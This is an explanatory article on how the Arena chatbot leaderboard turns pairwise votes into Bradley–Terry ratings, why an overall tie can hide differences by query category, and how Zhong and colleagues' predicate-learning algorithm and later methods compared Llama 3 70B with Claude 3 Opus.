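# Comparing two language models by category of query when their arena rankings look the same

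## How an arena turns votes into one ranking, and what the average leaves out

Arena is a public website where people compare AI chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The company behind the site uses millions of these votes to compute one score per model, and publishes a ranking by score. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. It became Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users.

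Scores near the top of the list are close together. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder were tied at 1,512 points in the overall text ranking, which Arena (2026) computed from 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Somebody who mostly writes code, or mostly writes fiction, cannot tell from that score which model to use. Two models can have the same score even if one is better at code and the other is better at fiction. To find out whether that is true of these two, one has to sort the individual votes by the kind of query the user typed.

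### Casting a vote

Users of the site can ask whatever they like. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the platform's methods, describes four voting options: the first answer is better, the second is better, a tie, or both are bad. Users who can't decide can continue the conversation before voting. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, then draws two new models for the next response. Users can also pick two named models and compare them side by side, but those votes don't count toward the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

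A decisive vote is one that names a winner. A model's win rate is the share of decisive votes it wins against a stated opponent or set of opponents.

In March 2026 the platform also began collecting votes from its ordinary one-to-one chats, by turning 10% of them into contests between two randomly drawn models. These votes have counted since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The user can choose either answer or skip, and Arena discards the skips.

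To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students look up facts and re-judge a sample of contests between models of the time. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with one another in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who overlooked factual errors. A single vote is therefore a noisy judgement, but it seems not much noisier than an expert's.

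### From votes to ratings

The obvious score would be each model's raw win rate. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the platform, point out the trouble with it: a model that happens to meet weak opponents will win more often than an equally good model that meets strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, deals with this by giving every competitor one number and deriving all the win probabilities from the differences between these numbers. On the scale that Arena uses, the probability that model i beats model j is

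P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is i's rating minus j's. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 100 points gives 64%, and a gap of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. The formula also runs backwards. If i wins a share p of its contests with j, the gap that corresponds to it is d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). Only differences matter: adding 1,000 points to every model would change no prediction.

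The platform fits the ratings to all the votes at once by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the numbers that make the recorded outcomes most probable. With only two models, the fit reproduces the observed win rate, but with hundreds it is a compromise because no single set of ratings will match every pair's win rate exactly. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would draw that pair of models, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate the result.

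Many people still call these numbers "Elo scores", after the chess rating system, and for the platform's first months that was accurate. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site with nine models and about 4,700 votes, used Elo ratings. Elo has the same formula for the win probability as the current method, but it calculates the ratings differently. After each game, it changes a player's rating by K × (actual result − expected result), where K is a constant that sets the size of the step, and doesn't use that game again. The order of the games therefore matters. If two models start level, K is 32, and each wins once, the model that won the second game ends up about 3 points ahead, although their records are identical.

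Online Elo gives more weight to recent games, which makes sense for chess players because their form changes, but not for a language model whose weights stay fixed. The platform switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023. In an update titled *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explained that most models are static and that the platform has the whole history of votes, so it doesn't need a method that works one game at a time. The online ratings had also fluctuated so much that LMSYS had been averaging them over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, which gave stable scores but confidence intervals that were too wide. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that where a true rating exists, the Bradley–Terry estimate converges to it, unlike the online estimate.

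In practice, the order of the models hardly changed. LMSYS kept the table heading "Arena Elo Rating" and the 400-point scale, which is probably why the old name is still used.

Ties shrink the gaps between models because LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. If a model wins 60% of the decisive votes against a rival, those votes alone imply a lead of 70 points. If a third of all votes between the two are ties, its score falls to 56.7% and its lead to 47 points. The early rating code, which a participant quoted in the forum thread *Human level representation*, treated "both are bad" votes the same way as ties. For simplicity, the worked examples below use only decisive votes.

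### A tie that hides a 70-point gap

Voters compare two hypothetical models, A and B, many times. Their queries fall into three categories: code, creative writing and everything else.

| Category | Share of votes | A's win rate | A's rating gap to B | Contribution to A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 30% | 40% | −70 | 12 percentage points |
| Creative writing | 30% | 60% | +70 | 18 percentage points |
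| Everything else | 40% | 50% | 0 | 20 percentage points |
| All queries | 100% | 50% | 0 | 50 percentage points |

Overall, A wins exactly half its contests, so the two models tie in the overall ranking. On code, A wins 40%, which puts it 400 × log10(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points, behind. That is a large gap compared with the top of the real ranking in November 2026, where only 26 points separated the first model from the tenth.

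A programmer whose queries are 90% code and 10% from the "everything else" row would prefer A's answer in 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50% = 41% of cases, which puts A about 63 points behind. A novelist whose queries are 90% writing and 10% "everything else" would prefer A's answer in 59% of cases, yet both users see the same ranking on the leaderboard.

The general rule is short. Write p_c for A's win rate in category c, and w_c for the share of decisive votes that fall in that category. Then

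overall win rate = Σ w_c × p_c.

The overall win rate is the average of the category win rates, weighted by the voters' mix of queries. Replacing the voters' shares, w_c, with another person's gives that person's win rate, assuming that their code queries resemble the voters' and that they judge answers much as the voters do. Either assumption can fail. The averaging must also use win rates, because rating gaps do not average in this way. For example, a model that wins 90% of the time on a quarter of queries and 40% on the rest has an overall lead of 17 rating points, while the weighted average of its two category gaps is 43.

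The ranking can change even when neither model has, because the weight of each category depends on what voters ask. Arena noted that the converted chats it began counting in May 2026 lean towards code, harder requests and longer queries. If such a shift raised the share of code in the invented example from 30% to 40%, A's overall win rate would fall to 49% and A would drop 7 points behind B, the same gap as between first and second place in the ranking of 22 November 2026.

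Real differences between categories can be far wider than in the invented case. In an early test, Chiang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 70B, both released in 2023, on 30 queries from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% on programming games in Python, 73% on database queries, 67% on poetry and 53% on film recommendations. Because a language model judged the answers and each topic had only 30 queries, database queries and poetry could easily swap places, but the gap between Python games and film recommendations is too large to be chance.

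A Bradley–Terry rating averages over differences between users as well as between queries. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations of users choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users prefer the models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% prefer them in exactly the reverse order. The second consists of ten equal groups with different preferences, arranged so that every pair of models gets the same 60–40 split as in the first. No method that uses only pairwise win rates can distinguish these populations, and the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f for both. Yet in the second population every user's favourite is among the top three, while in the first the top three are the models that 40% of users like least.

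The same researchers then simulated users from real Arena votes, treating each of the 20 largest query categories as a cluster of people with similar tastes. When users kept fairly close to their cluster's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top five left out a model that more than a fifth of users preferred to all five. The simulation somewhat exaggerates the division because it ties each user to a single category, while many real users ask about more than one.

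### Could a model win every category and still rank lower?

Readers who know Simpson's paradox may worry that combining categories could reverse the order of two models, which would be worse than a misleading tie. In the paradox, one option does better in every subgroup but worse overall. For example, a hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases but a worse overall rate, because it treats a larger share of severe cases.

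This cannot happen in a direct contest between two models, because both answer the same queries and so face the same mix of categories. If A wins more than half the decisive votes in each category, then every p_c in the sum above exceeds one half, and so does their weighted average. A model that leads its rival in their direct contests must therefore lead in at least one category.

An Arena rating, however, rests mainly on contests with other models. The 427 models on the list make 90,951 possible pairs, and many of these never met, because the site had withdrawn one model before the other arrived. The Bradley–Terry model ranks such a pair through shared opponents, and there the mixes can differ. Suppose that X and Y have never met, but both have met Z:

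| | Win rate against Z on code | Win rate against Z on creative writing | Share of code in its votes against Z | Pooled win rate against Z | Rating relative to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 70% | 80% | 46% | −28 |
| Y | 35% | 65% | 20% | 59% | +63 |

X does better than Y in both categories. A Bradley–Terry fit to the code votes alone would put X 37 points ahead, and a fit to the creative votes alone would put it 40 points ahead, but the pooled fit puts Y ahead by 91. Most of the votes comparing X with Z come from queries where Z is strong.

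Drawing models at random guards against this at any given time, because all the models on the site then face roughly the same mix of queries. But the mix changes over months, so a model removed early was rated on a different mix from later models. Singh and colleagues found that the share of queries in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and that the Chinese share rose to 16.4% in March 2024, then fell to 6.2% in January 2025.

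To see what this could do to a ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated four models over 2,000 votes in which the queries shifted from one task to another. The second model beat the fourth 90% of the time on the early task and only 20% on the later one. When the fourth model retired halfway through, the second kept its early wins and never suffered the later defeats, and the final order of the models differed from the one that resulted when all four stayed. The researchers chose the win probabilities themselves, and what they produced was a changed ranking, which is a weaker result than a full Simpson reversal. So the simulation establishes that the mechanism works without measuring how often it matters on the real site. (Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

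LMSYS found a possible case in 2023, when it separated two versions of GPT-4 in its records. The March version was rated 1,201, and the June version that had replaced it was rated 1,152. One possible explanation LMSYS listed was that the users and their queries had changed around the time of the switch. To check, LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well. This is evidence that the change in users and queries did not explain the whole gap in ratings.

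Arena reweights its votes, and its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the scores therefore "remain unbiased" however the site sets the chances of drawing each model. That is reasonable as a correction for how often two models meet, but it does not obviously correct for the kinds of query they met on. The weights that Chiang and colleagues describe depend on the pair of models, not on the category of the query, and no weight can supply votes on new kinds of query for a model that has already left the site. The problem should be small for two models that are both on the site now and joined at about the same time. The safest check is to look at their direct contests, if there are enough.

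### The case for one ranking

The overall ranking is still reasonable given what it was designed to do. When Zheng and colleagues designed the site, they wanted a system that could handle more models than anyone could compare pair by pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and give a unique order, so that for any two models one could say which was higher or that they were tied. One number per model meets all three goals. They were also already planning to add rankings by type of task.

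The overall ranking also has the most data. Arena (2026) fits its category leaderboard for software and IT services only to votes on queries of that kind. Even this unusually large category had 3,086,586 votes on 22 November 2026, about a third of the overall total. Fewer votes mean wider margins of error, so a careless reader of category tables will find differences that are only noise. Readers of the overall ranking also don't have to decide which queries count as code, and aren't tempted to search dozens of categories for one in which a favourite model wins. Arena now prints a range of plausible ranks beside each position, which helps with the noise, but the range covers only uncertainty about the average. A model with a very narrow range may still vary a great deal from one kind of query to another.

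The average is the right quantity for someone whose queries are as varied as the voters'. A company choosing one assistant for a large staff may also have no better guess at what its staff will ask than the voters' mix of queries. How good that guess is depends on who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that the queries might not reflect professional use. Singh and colleagues mention a released sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

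A large overall gap between two models limits how much the results by category can depart from the overall ranking. If a model wins a share W of its direct contests with a rival, the categories in which the rival does at least as well can hold at most 2 × (1 − W) of the queries. If they held more, the model's average would fall below W even if it won every contest in the other categories. At a gap of 400 points, the limit is 18% of queries, so most users don't need to compare the models by category. At a gap of zero, the limit is 100%, and the overall ranking doesn't restrict how far apart the two models may be on code or fiction. Researchers went back to the votes to see how Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024 by Meta and Anthropic, differed by category.

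## Llama 3 70B against Claude 3 Opus: learning the categories from the votes

In spring 2024, Llama 3 70B reached about the same overall rating as Claude 3 Opus. Many people took this as a sign that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up with commercial ones. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama was about as good as Claude at everything, or clearly better at some things and worse at others.

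Picking categories in advance, such as code and fiction, and computing a win rate for each can only reveal differences in the categories somebody thought to check. The researchers, all at Berkeley, wanted an algorithm that would find the categories from the votes and describe each one in plain English.

### Queries as rows of zeros and ones

The method uses predicates, which are properties written in plain language that are true or false of a query, such as "contains code snippets". A labeller marks each predicate 1 if it is true of the query and 0 if it is false, so three predicates turn each query into a row of three digits. A person can do the labelling, but reading thousands of queries is slow, so the researchers used a language model.

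Zhong explains the idea with an example about images in *augmenting statistical models with natural language*, a guest post on his supervisor's blog. Suppose somebody wants to know what kinds of image became more common on Twitter after 2020. They would think up some features, such as "contains a medical concept", check every image for every feature, and fit a logistic regression to the resulting table. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and converts the total into a probability. Traditional statistics covers only the regression. Thinking up the features and checking the images for them takes most of the human effort, and Zhong wanted to automate that part too.

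For the comparison of Llama and Claude, the people who ran Arena gave the researchers a set of user queries with votes. For each query x, the researchers set y = 1 if the voter preferred Llama's answer and y = 0 otherwise, and they asked the algorithm for K = 3 predicates. With two possible outcomes, their model comes down to

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x).

Here f₁(x) is the labeller's answer, 0 or 1, for the first predicate, w₁ is that predicate's weight, and so on. A positive weight means that Llama tends to win when the predicate is true. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model but on a different scale, and multiplying s by 174 turns it into a rating gap. So the regression is a Bradley–Terry comparison of two models in which the gap depends on the query.

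The algorithm chooses both the predicates and the weights to minimise the loss, which is the sum over all votes of −log(the predicted probability of the actual outcome). Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693 per vote. Correctly predicting 60% for a category that Llama wins 60% of the time gives an average loss of 0.673 per vote. Even a real difference between categories therefore lowers the loss very little, so the algorithm has only a weak signal to learn from.

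Two details of the set-up could matter. The formula has no constant term, so a query for which all three answers are 0 always gets a prediction of 50%. That is reasonable for two models with similar ratings, but the true rate could be different. The description of the data also doesn't mention ties. If "otherwise" included them, a category with many ties would look like a weakness of Llama's. For example, if a third of the votes on code were ties and the models split the rest evenly, y would be 1 for only 33% of the code queries.

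### Searching for the predicates

If the predicates are known, fitting the weights is routine. Finding the predicates is much harder, because there are endlessly many English phrases and gradient descent, the usual way to fit a model with many parameters, doesn't work on them directly. It changes each number a little in whichever direction reduces the loss, but a phrase like "contains code snippets" can't be changed gradually into "asks about mathematics".

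Zhong and colleagues get around this by temporarily replacing each predicate with something that can change smoothly. A neural network first converts every query into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The algorithm then replaces the predicate with another arrow in the same space, and the labeller's 0 or 1 with the dot product of the two arrows, which is large when they point in nearly the same direction. If the predicate's arrow points towards programming, programming queries get high values and recipes get low ones. The researchers call this substitution a continuous relaxation.

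The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick three queries at random and use their embeddings as the first three directions.
2. Fit the weights while holding the directions fixed, then fit the directions by gradient descent while holding the weights fixed. Do this ten times.
3. For each direction, take a sample of queries and sort them by their dot product with it. Show the sorted list to a language model, and ask for predicates that describe the queries near the top of the scale.
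4. Have the labeller check the suggested predicates against the queries. Rank the suggestions by how strongly the labeller's answers correlate with the dot products, and adopt the best one for each direction.
5. Refit the weights, now using the labeller's zeros and ones.
6. Find the least useful predicate, meaning the one whose removal would increase the loss least. Start a new random direction in its place, and fit that direction while the other two predicates stay as they are. Name it as in steps 3 and 4, but this time keep several candidates and calculate the loss with each. Adopt the best, or keep the old predicate if no candidate beats it.
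7. Repeat step 6 a fixed number of times.

In their benchmark experiments, the researchers kept five candidates in step 6 and repeated the step ten times. Because the old predicate is always one of the options, the fit to the votes can't get worse from one round to the next. But it can improve by chance, because the algorithm uses the same votes to suggest the predicates, choose between them and set the weights.

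The model that names the predicates receives queries and scores, but not the votes. The votes affect the names only through the direction that gradient descent has found. This design is good because a language model told that it was comparing Llama with Claude might repeat what people say about them online, and its predicates would sound plausible whether or not the votes supported them.

For real user queries, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to name the predicates and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the queries. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was the cheapest model they trusted with complicated predicates. Anthropic also made Claude 3 Opus, one of the two models being compared, but this should do little harm because the labeller only judged things like whether a query contained code, and wasn't shown the answers.

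### Why not simply ask a language model?

Showing a language model some queries that Llama won and some that it lost, and asking how they differ, would be much simpler but unreliable, because a prompt holds only a limited number of examples and votes are noisy. In the invented case from the start, code makes up 30% of queries, and one of two evenly matched models wins 40% of the code contests. A sample of 50 wins and 50 losses for that model would contain, on average, about 12 code queries among the wins and 18 among the losses. In about one such sample in ten, chance would erase or reverse the difference. Even in a typical sample, the language model would have to notice this difference among all the others between the two lists, many of them accidental.

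The relaxation uses every vote at once, so a weak pattern spread over thousands of queries can still shift the direction. The queries are then sorted before the language model has to name the pattern, which makes the pattern much easier to see.

To measure how much each part helps, Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark with known answers. They took 5,000 *New York Times* articles, translated some into French, German and Spanish, and sorted them into 20 classes. Each class combined a topic, a place and a language, such as English articles about sport in Japan. They gave the algorithm the articles and their class numbers, and it had to recover the 12 predicates they had used to define the classes.

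They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of articles picked out by the learned predicate that have the property) and recall (the share of articles with the property that the predicate picks out). A perfect match scores 1. They also had GPT-4 judge whether each learned predicate meant the same as the original (1 point), something related (0.5) or something else (0). Each figure below is an average over five runs.

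| Version | F1, classification | Similarity of wording, classification | F1, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Without relaxation: tries randomly chosen suggestions | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Without refinement: stops after the first naming | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Prompting alone | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the algorithm had to sort texts into topics without class numbers. In the classification test, which is closer to the Llama comparison, refinement matters most. Removing refinement lowers F1 by 0.15, while removing relaxation lowers it by only 0.05. So for this kind of problem, most of the benefit seems to come from testing a predicate on the data and replacing it if it doesn't help.

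The benchmark is also far easier than the real problem. An article's class number determines its topic, place and language exactly. A vote is a single yes or no, and in a category where Llama wins 40% of the time, four votes in ten go against the category's overall result. In another test, the researchers replaced the embeddings with codes that carry no information about which texts are similar. F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.50 in the clustering test, but only from 0.73 to 0.72 in the classification test. The class numbers were so informative that the algorithm hardly needed information about which articles were alike. With noisy votes it would have to rely on similar queries to average out the noise, and the benchmark didn't test that. An F1 of 0.73 is good evidence that the parts of the algorithm work together, but it isn't an estimate of how often the algorithm finds the right categories in Arena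 votes.

### What the votes showed

The algorithm found that Llama 3 70B did better when a query "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question", and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". Analysts at Arena had reached much the same conclusion by studying Llama 3 by hand.

Zhong and colleagues give the direction of the three differences but not their size, since they report no weights for the three predicates. They also don't say how many votes they used, and they report no confidence intervals for the comparison and no test on votes kept out of the algorithm's search. The appendix gives further details of two other applications, which sorted ChatGPT queries into a taxonomy and tracked them over time, but not of this one.

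To illustrate what such a model would predict, suppose the algorithm had returned weights of +0.4 for open-ended questions, −0.5 for technical questions and −0.3 for code.

| Invented query | Open-ended | Technical | Code | Sum s | Llama's predicted win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it ever right to lie to a friend? | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | 60% | +69 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
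| How does a heat pump work? | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% | −87 |
| Why does this function crash? (with the function pasted in) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 31% | −139 |
| How should cities prepare for self-driving cars? | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 48% | −17 |

These would be large differences. Two models with the same overall rating would be about 140 points apart for somebody debugging code.

The weight of −0.3 for code is only the extra deficit Llama has on a technical question when it contains code. Nearly every query that contains code is also technical, so both weights apply and Llama's deficit on it is −0.8. A predicate's weight depends on which other predicates are in the list. Without "presents a technical question", the same votes would have given code a weight of about −0.8.

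Overlap also makes the separate weights unstable. Suppose there are 1,000 decisive votes and the labeller marks 300 queries as technical, none of them open-ended. Of these, 250 contain code, and no other queries do. Only the 50 technical queries without code help separate how much of Llama's deficit goes with being technical from how much goes with containing code. If Llama wins 19 of these 50, the weights are about −0.5 for technical and −0.3 for code, as in the table. If it wins 22, they are −0.24 and −0.56, and code looks like the main problem. If it wins 16, they are −0.75 and −0.05, and code hardly seems to matter. A difference of three votes either way could easily happen by chance. In all three cases, Llama's predicted chance of winning on a technical query with code stays at 31%, because the 250 votes on such queries determine the sum of the two weights.

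If two predicates were true of exactly the same queries, the votes would determine only the sum of their weights, not how it splits between them. So when predicates overlap, predictions for common kinds of query can be reliable even when the individual weights aren't. In the real result, "presents a technical question" and "contains code snippets" may be two separate weaknesses of Llama's or the same one. To find out, one would need Llama's win rate on technical questions without code and the number of votes behind it.

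The missing held-out test is more serious than the missing weights. The researchers' other analyses of user queries used between 1,000 and about 2,000 queries each, because labelling was slow, and the taxonomy alone involved trying about 100 predicates. Suppose an algorithm tries 50 predicates on 1,000 votes, each true of half the queries, and all unrelated to each other and to who wins. On average, Llama's win rate will still differ by about 8 percentage points between queries where the best predicate is true and queries where it is false. A reader who sees only that predicate can't tell such an accident from a real difference. A few hundred fresh votes that played no part in choosing the predicate would give an unbiased, though still noisy, estimate.

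This finding is still quite believable because the predicates are consistent with each other, they match what the Arena analysts found, and nothing in the procedure biased the algorithm towards that answer. An unexpected predicate with no outside support would deserve much less trust.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow, because the labeller has to check each candidate predicate against every query. In the taxonomy, about 100 predicates and 1,024 queries required roughly 100,000 language model calls. Money was less of a problem, since all their applications together cost at most $50, but providers limit how many calls a customer can make per minute. The results also depend on the labeller's accuracy, and the predicates are sometimes redundant. In the taxonomy, "dialogue writing" appeared under two headings. The researchers suggested training a small, fast model for labelling,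 and having a language model compare predicates in pairs to remove near-duplicates. They also warned that the predicates show correlations, not causes, and that people should use the algorithm only for research.

The redundancy may remain because the algorithm keeps a predicate unless it finds a better one, and it found none in a handful of random restarts. This is still a little surprising, since step 6 tries to replace the predicate that adds least, and a near-duplicate adds almost nothing.

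### Later methods

Several groups have since worked on the same problem, and one of them tested Zhong's algorithm on held-out data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called HypotheSAEs, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find features before trying to predict the outcome. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts each embedding into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Because only a few features can be active for any one text, each tends to stand for a single recognisable idea, such as surprise or food poisoning. The network learns these features from the texts alone. A regression then selects the features that predict the outcome, and a language model then names the selected features.

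Movva and colleagues compared the methods on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. Each method proposed 20 predicates per dataset, and a labeller applied these to texts that the methods hadn't seen. The researchers counted a predicate as a success if it helped to predict the outcome after accounting for the other 19, which penalised near-duplicates. HypotheSAEs had 45 successes out of 60, and Zhong's algorithm had 24.

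The headlines are the closest parallel to Arena votes. For each article, the website Upworthy had shown different visitors different headlines, and the task was to predict which of two got more clicks. Zhong's algorithm had 5 successes out of 20, and HypotheSAEs had 15. If predicates learned from votes behave similarly, most of those from a single run may fail a strict test on new votes, either because the pattern arose by chance or because another predicate already covers it.

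These results come from the inventors of the rival method. On the speeches, they limited the cost by training Zhong's algorithm on only 20,000 examples, while their own method had 114,000. Both methods had the full training set on the headlines.

The savings in time and money are less open to dispute. On the speeches, Zhong's algorithm took 905 minutes and cost $69.92, while HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, even though it used more data. A sparse autoencoder computes all its features for a text in one quick pass, whereas Zhong's algorithm needs a separate call to a language model for every pair of text and predicate. These savings remove the main practical obstacle to running such a search on hundreds of thousands of votes.

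Movva and colleagues also proved a result that applies to any method that first finds a numerical pattern and then names it. Write S for the difference in average outcome between texts with a feature and texts without it. Replacing the feature by its plain-language name changes S by at most

(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the feature or without the named property).

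Precision is the proportion of texts matching the name that have the feature, and recall is the proportion of texts with the feature that match the name. Suppose 20% of queries have a feature, and Llama wins 40% of these and 55% of the rest, so S is 15 percentage points. If the name also fits 20% of queries, with a precision and recall of 90%, then using the name instead of the feature changes S by at most 0.1/0.8, or 12.5 points, which would leave only 2.5 points. If the mismatched queries are typical of the groups they come from, the loss is only about 2 points. Still, when differences are as small as those between closely ranked models, a slightly wrong name can hide much of a real effect, so there is good reason to measure the win rate again using the name itself.

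Movva and a second team, including Milli, applied sparse autoencoders directly to votes on chatbots in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). They subtracted the embedding of one answer from that of the other and trained the autoencoder on the differences. Each of its 32 features therefore describes a way two answers to the same query can differ, such as one using lists where the other has paragraphs. The researchers made two checks that Zhong's comparison lacks. They had a language model apply each description to 300 held-out pairs of answers, and threw out descriptions that didn't match the feature. They also controlled for the difference in length between the answers when estimating how a feature affects the win rate, because voters often prefer longer answers.

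In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. Refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect. The researchers looked at examples and found that the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests, and that voters had overwhelmingly preferred the less safe answer. They reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and recalculated the ratings. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

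The readable features predict votes fairly well. Their average AUC over seven datasets of human preferences was 0.672. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model trained specifically to predict the votes, with no requirement that its predictions be explainable, scored 0.766. The gap was smaller on the Arena data, where the features achieved 93% of that model's improvement over guessing.

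The team also compared its method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which shows a language model individual pairs of answers and has it suggest the principles behind people's choices. Across five datasets, 43 of the autoencoder's top 50 features significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also tended to be vague, for example that an answer should be creative and clear. On Arena, they covered neither formatting nor the preference for unsafe answers. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that prompting alone did worst in their benchmark.

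Despite these improvements, *What's In My Human Feedback?* can't replace the 2024 comparison. Like VibeCheck, another method for describing how models' answers differ, it shows what voters like in an answer, not which kinds of query one model handles better than another. It also leaves out mathematics and coding questions, because the researchers wanted to study taste rather than correctness, so it provides no evidence about the area where Llama 3 seemed weakest. But it suggests another explanation to check when a model does badly in a category. The model may be just as capable there but refuse more often or format its answers differently.

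*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses the overlap between predicates more directly. It modifies the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for variables that the researcher names beforehand. An analyst comparing Llama and Claude could name "technical question" as such a variable, then look for features that still help to predict the winner. If code were still among them, it would be a weakness separate from technical questions in general.

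In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) name the dimensions first and fit the preference model afterwards. They ask a language model for reasons to choose each option in a series of pairs. The language model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films, and the researchers then find the direction in embedding space that matches each name. Because the dimensions have names, people can read and correct what the system has inferred about their preferences. The paper reports two pre-registered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Restricting the preference model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and people's corrections improved them further.

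The method's dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between answers from language models, compared with 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't run an experiment with people on language model answers, so it is unclear how much the method would help with Arena votes. The low figure suggests that a short list of sensible-sounding reasons leaves out most of the ways two answers can differ, though many of those may not matter to voters.

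*EvalTree* (2025) is the successor that stays closest to the original question. It sorts Arena's queries into a tree of capabilities, from broad to narrow, ranks 64 models by Elo score at every node, and looks for nodes where a strong model such as GPT-4 ranks unexpectedly low. Like Zhong's algorithm, it names kinds of query on which a model does badly, and it does this for many models at once. The results still need to be checked on held-out votes, because a search through many nodes will also find some ranks that are low by chance.

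## The arena analysts' own study of Llama 3, and what the agreement shows

Zhong and colleagues cited LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* in support of their three predicates. Arena's analysts published the study on 8 May 2024, twenty days after Meta released the model. Llama 3 70B had quickly climbed to the top of the English ranking, and the analysts wanted to know why voters rated it level with the best commercial models.

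They looked at its contests with five of those models: Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Opponent | Decisive votes | Llama's win rate | Decisive votes without duplicate queries | Llama's win rate without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,328 | 51.28% | 1,171 | 51.58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,620 | 50.06% | 1,437 | 49.48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1,437 | 47.74% | 1,287 | 47.73% |
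| GPT-4, January 2024 preview | 881 | 48.58% | 779 | 49.04% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 preview | 349 | 50.72% | 307 | 52.12% |

Voters compared Llama with Opus 1,959 times and picked no winner in 631. Llama won 681 of the other 1,328, which corresponds to a lead of 9 rating points. Against all five opponents together, it won 2,783 of 5,615 decisive votes, or 49.6%. An average this close to 50% could result from almost any pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

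### Votes by topic

The analysts had Llama 3 70B itself sort the queries into topics, using a list that the AI company Reka had published. Llama's win rate was high for brainstorming and writing, and lowest for technical tasks with a definite answer, such as mathematics and translation.

Llama's best topic, however, was data processing, which mostly meant parsing text and manipulating tables. The topic contained only 19 contests, so a single vote moves the win rate by at least 5 percentage points, and LMSYS called the result inconclusive. A model that is exactly as good as its opponents will win 12 or more of 19 decisive votes, a win rate of at least 63%, about 18% of the time. If there were ten topics of this size and no real differences, the chance that at least one would reach 63% is 86%. The data-processing result therefore neither contradicts nor supports the general pattern that Llama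 was weak on technical work.

Small topics are hard to avoid in this kind of study. *BigCodeArena* (2025) later used the same design on coding votes alone, with GPT-4.1-mini sorting the queries into six topics. Web development made up 36.1% of the queries and diagrams 3.1%. A topic with a 3.1% share of the decisive votes between Llama and Opus would contain 41 votes.

### Votes by difficulty

LMSYS also used GPT-4 Turbo to score each query's difficulty against seven criteria: whether it asks for a specific output, needs knowledge of a particular field, has several parts or levels, requires problem-solving, calls for creativity, needs technical accuracy, and relates to the real world. The score is the number of criteria met, from 0 to 7.

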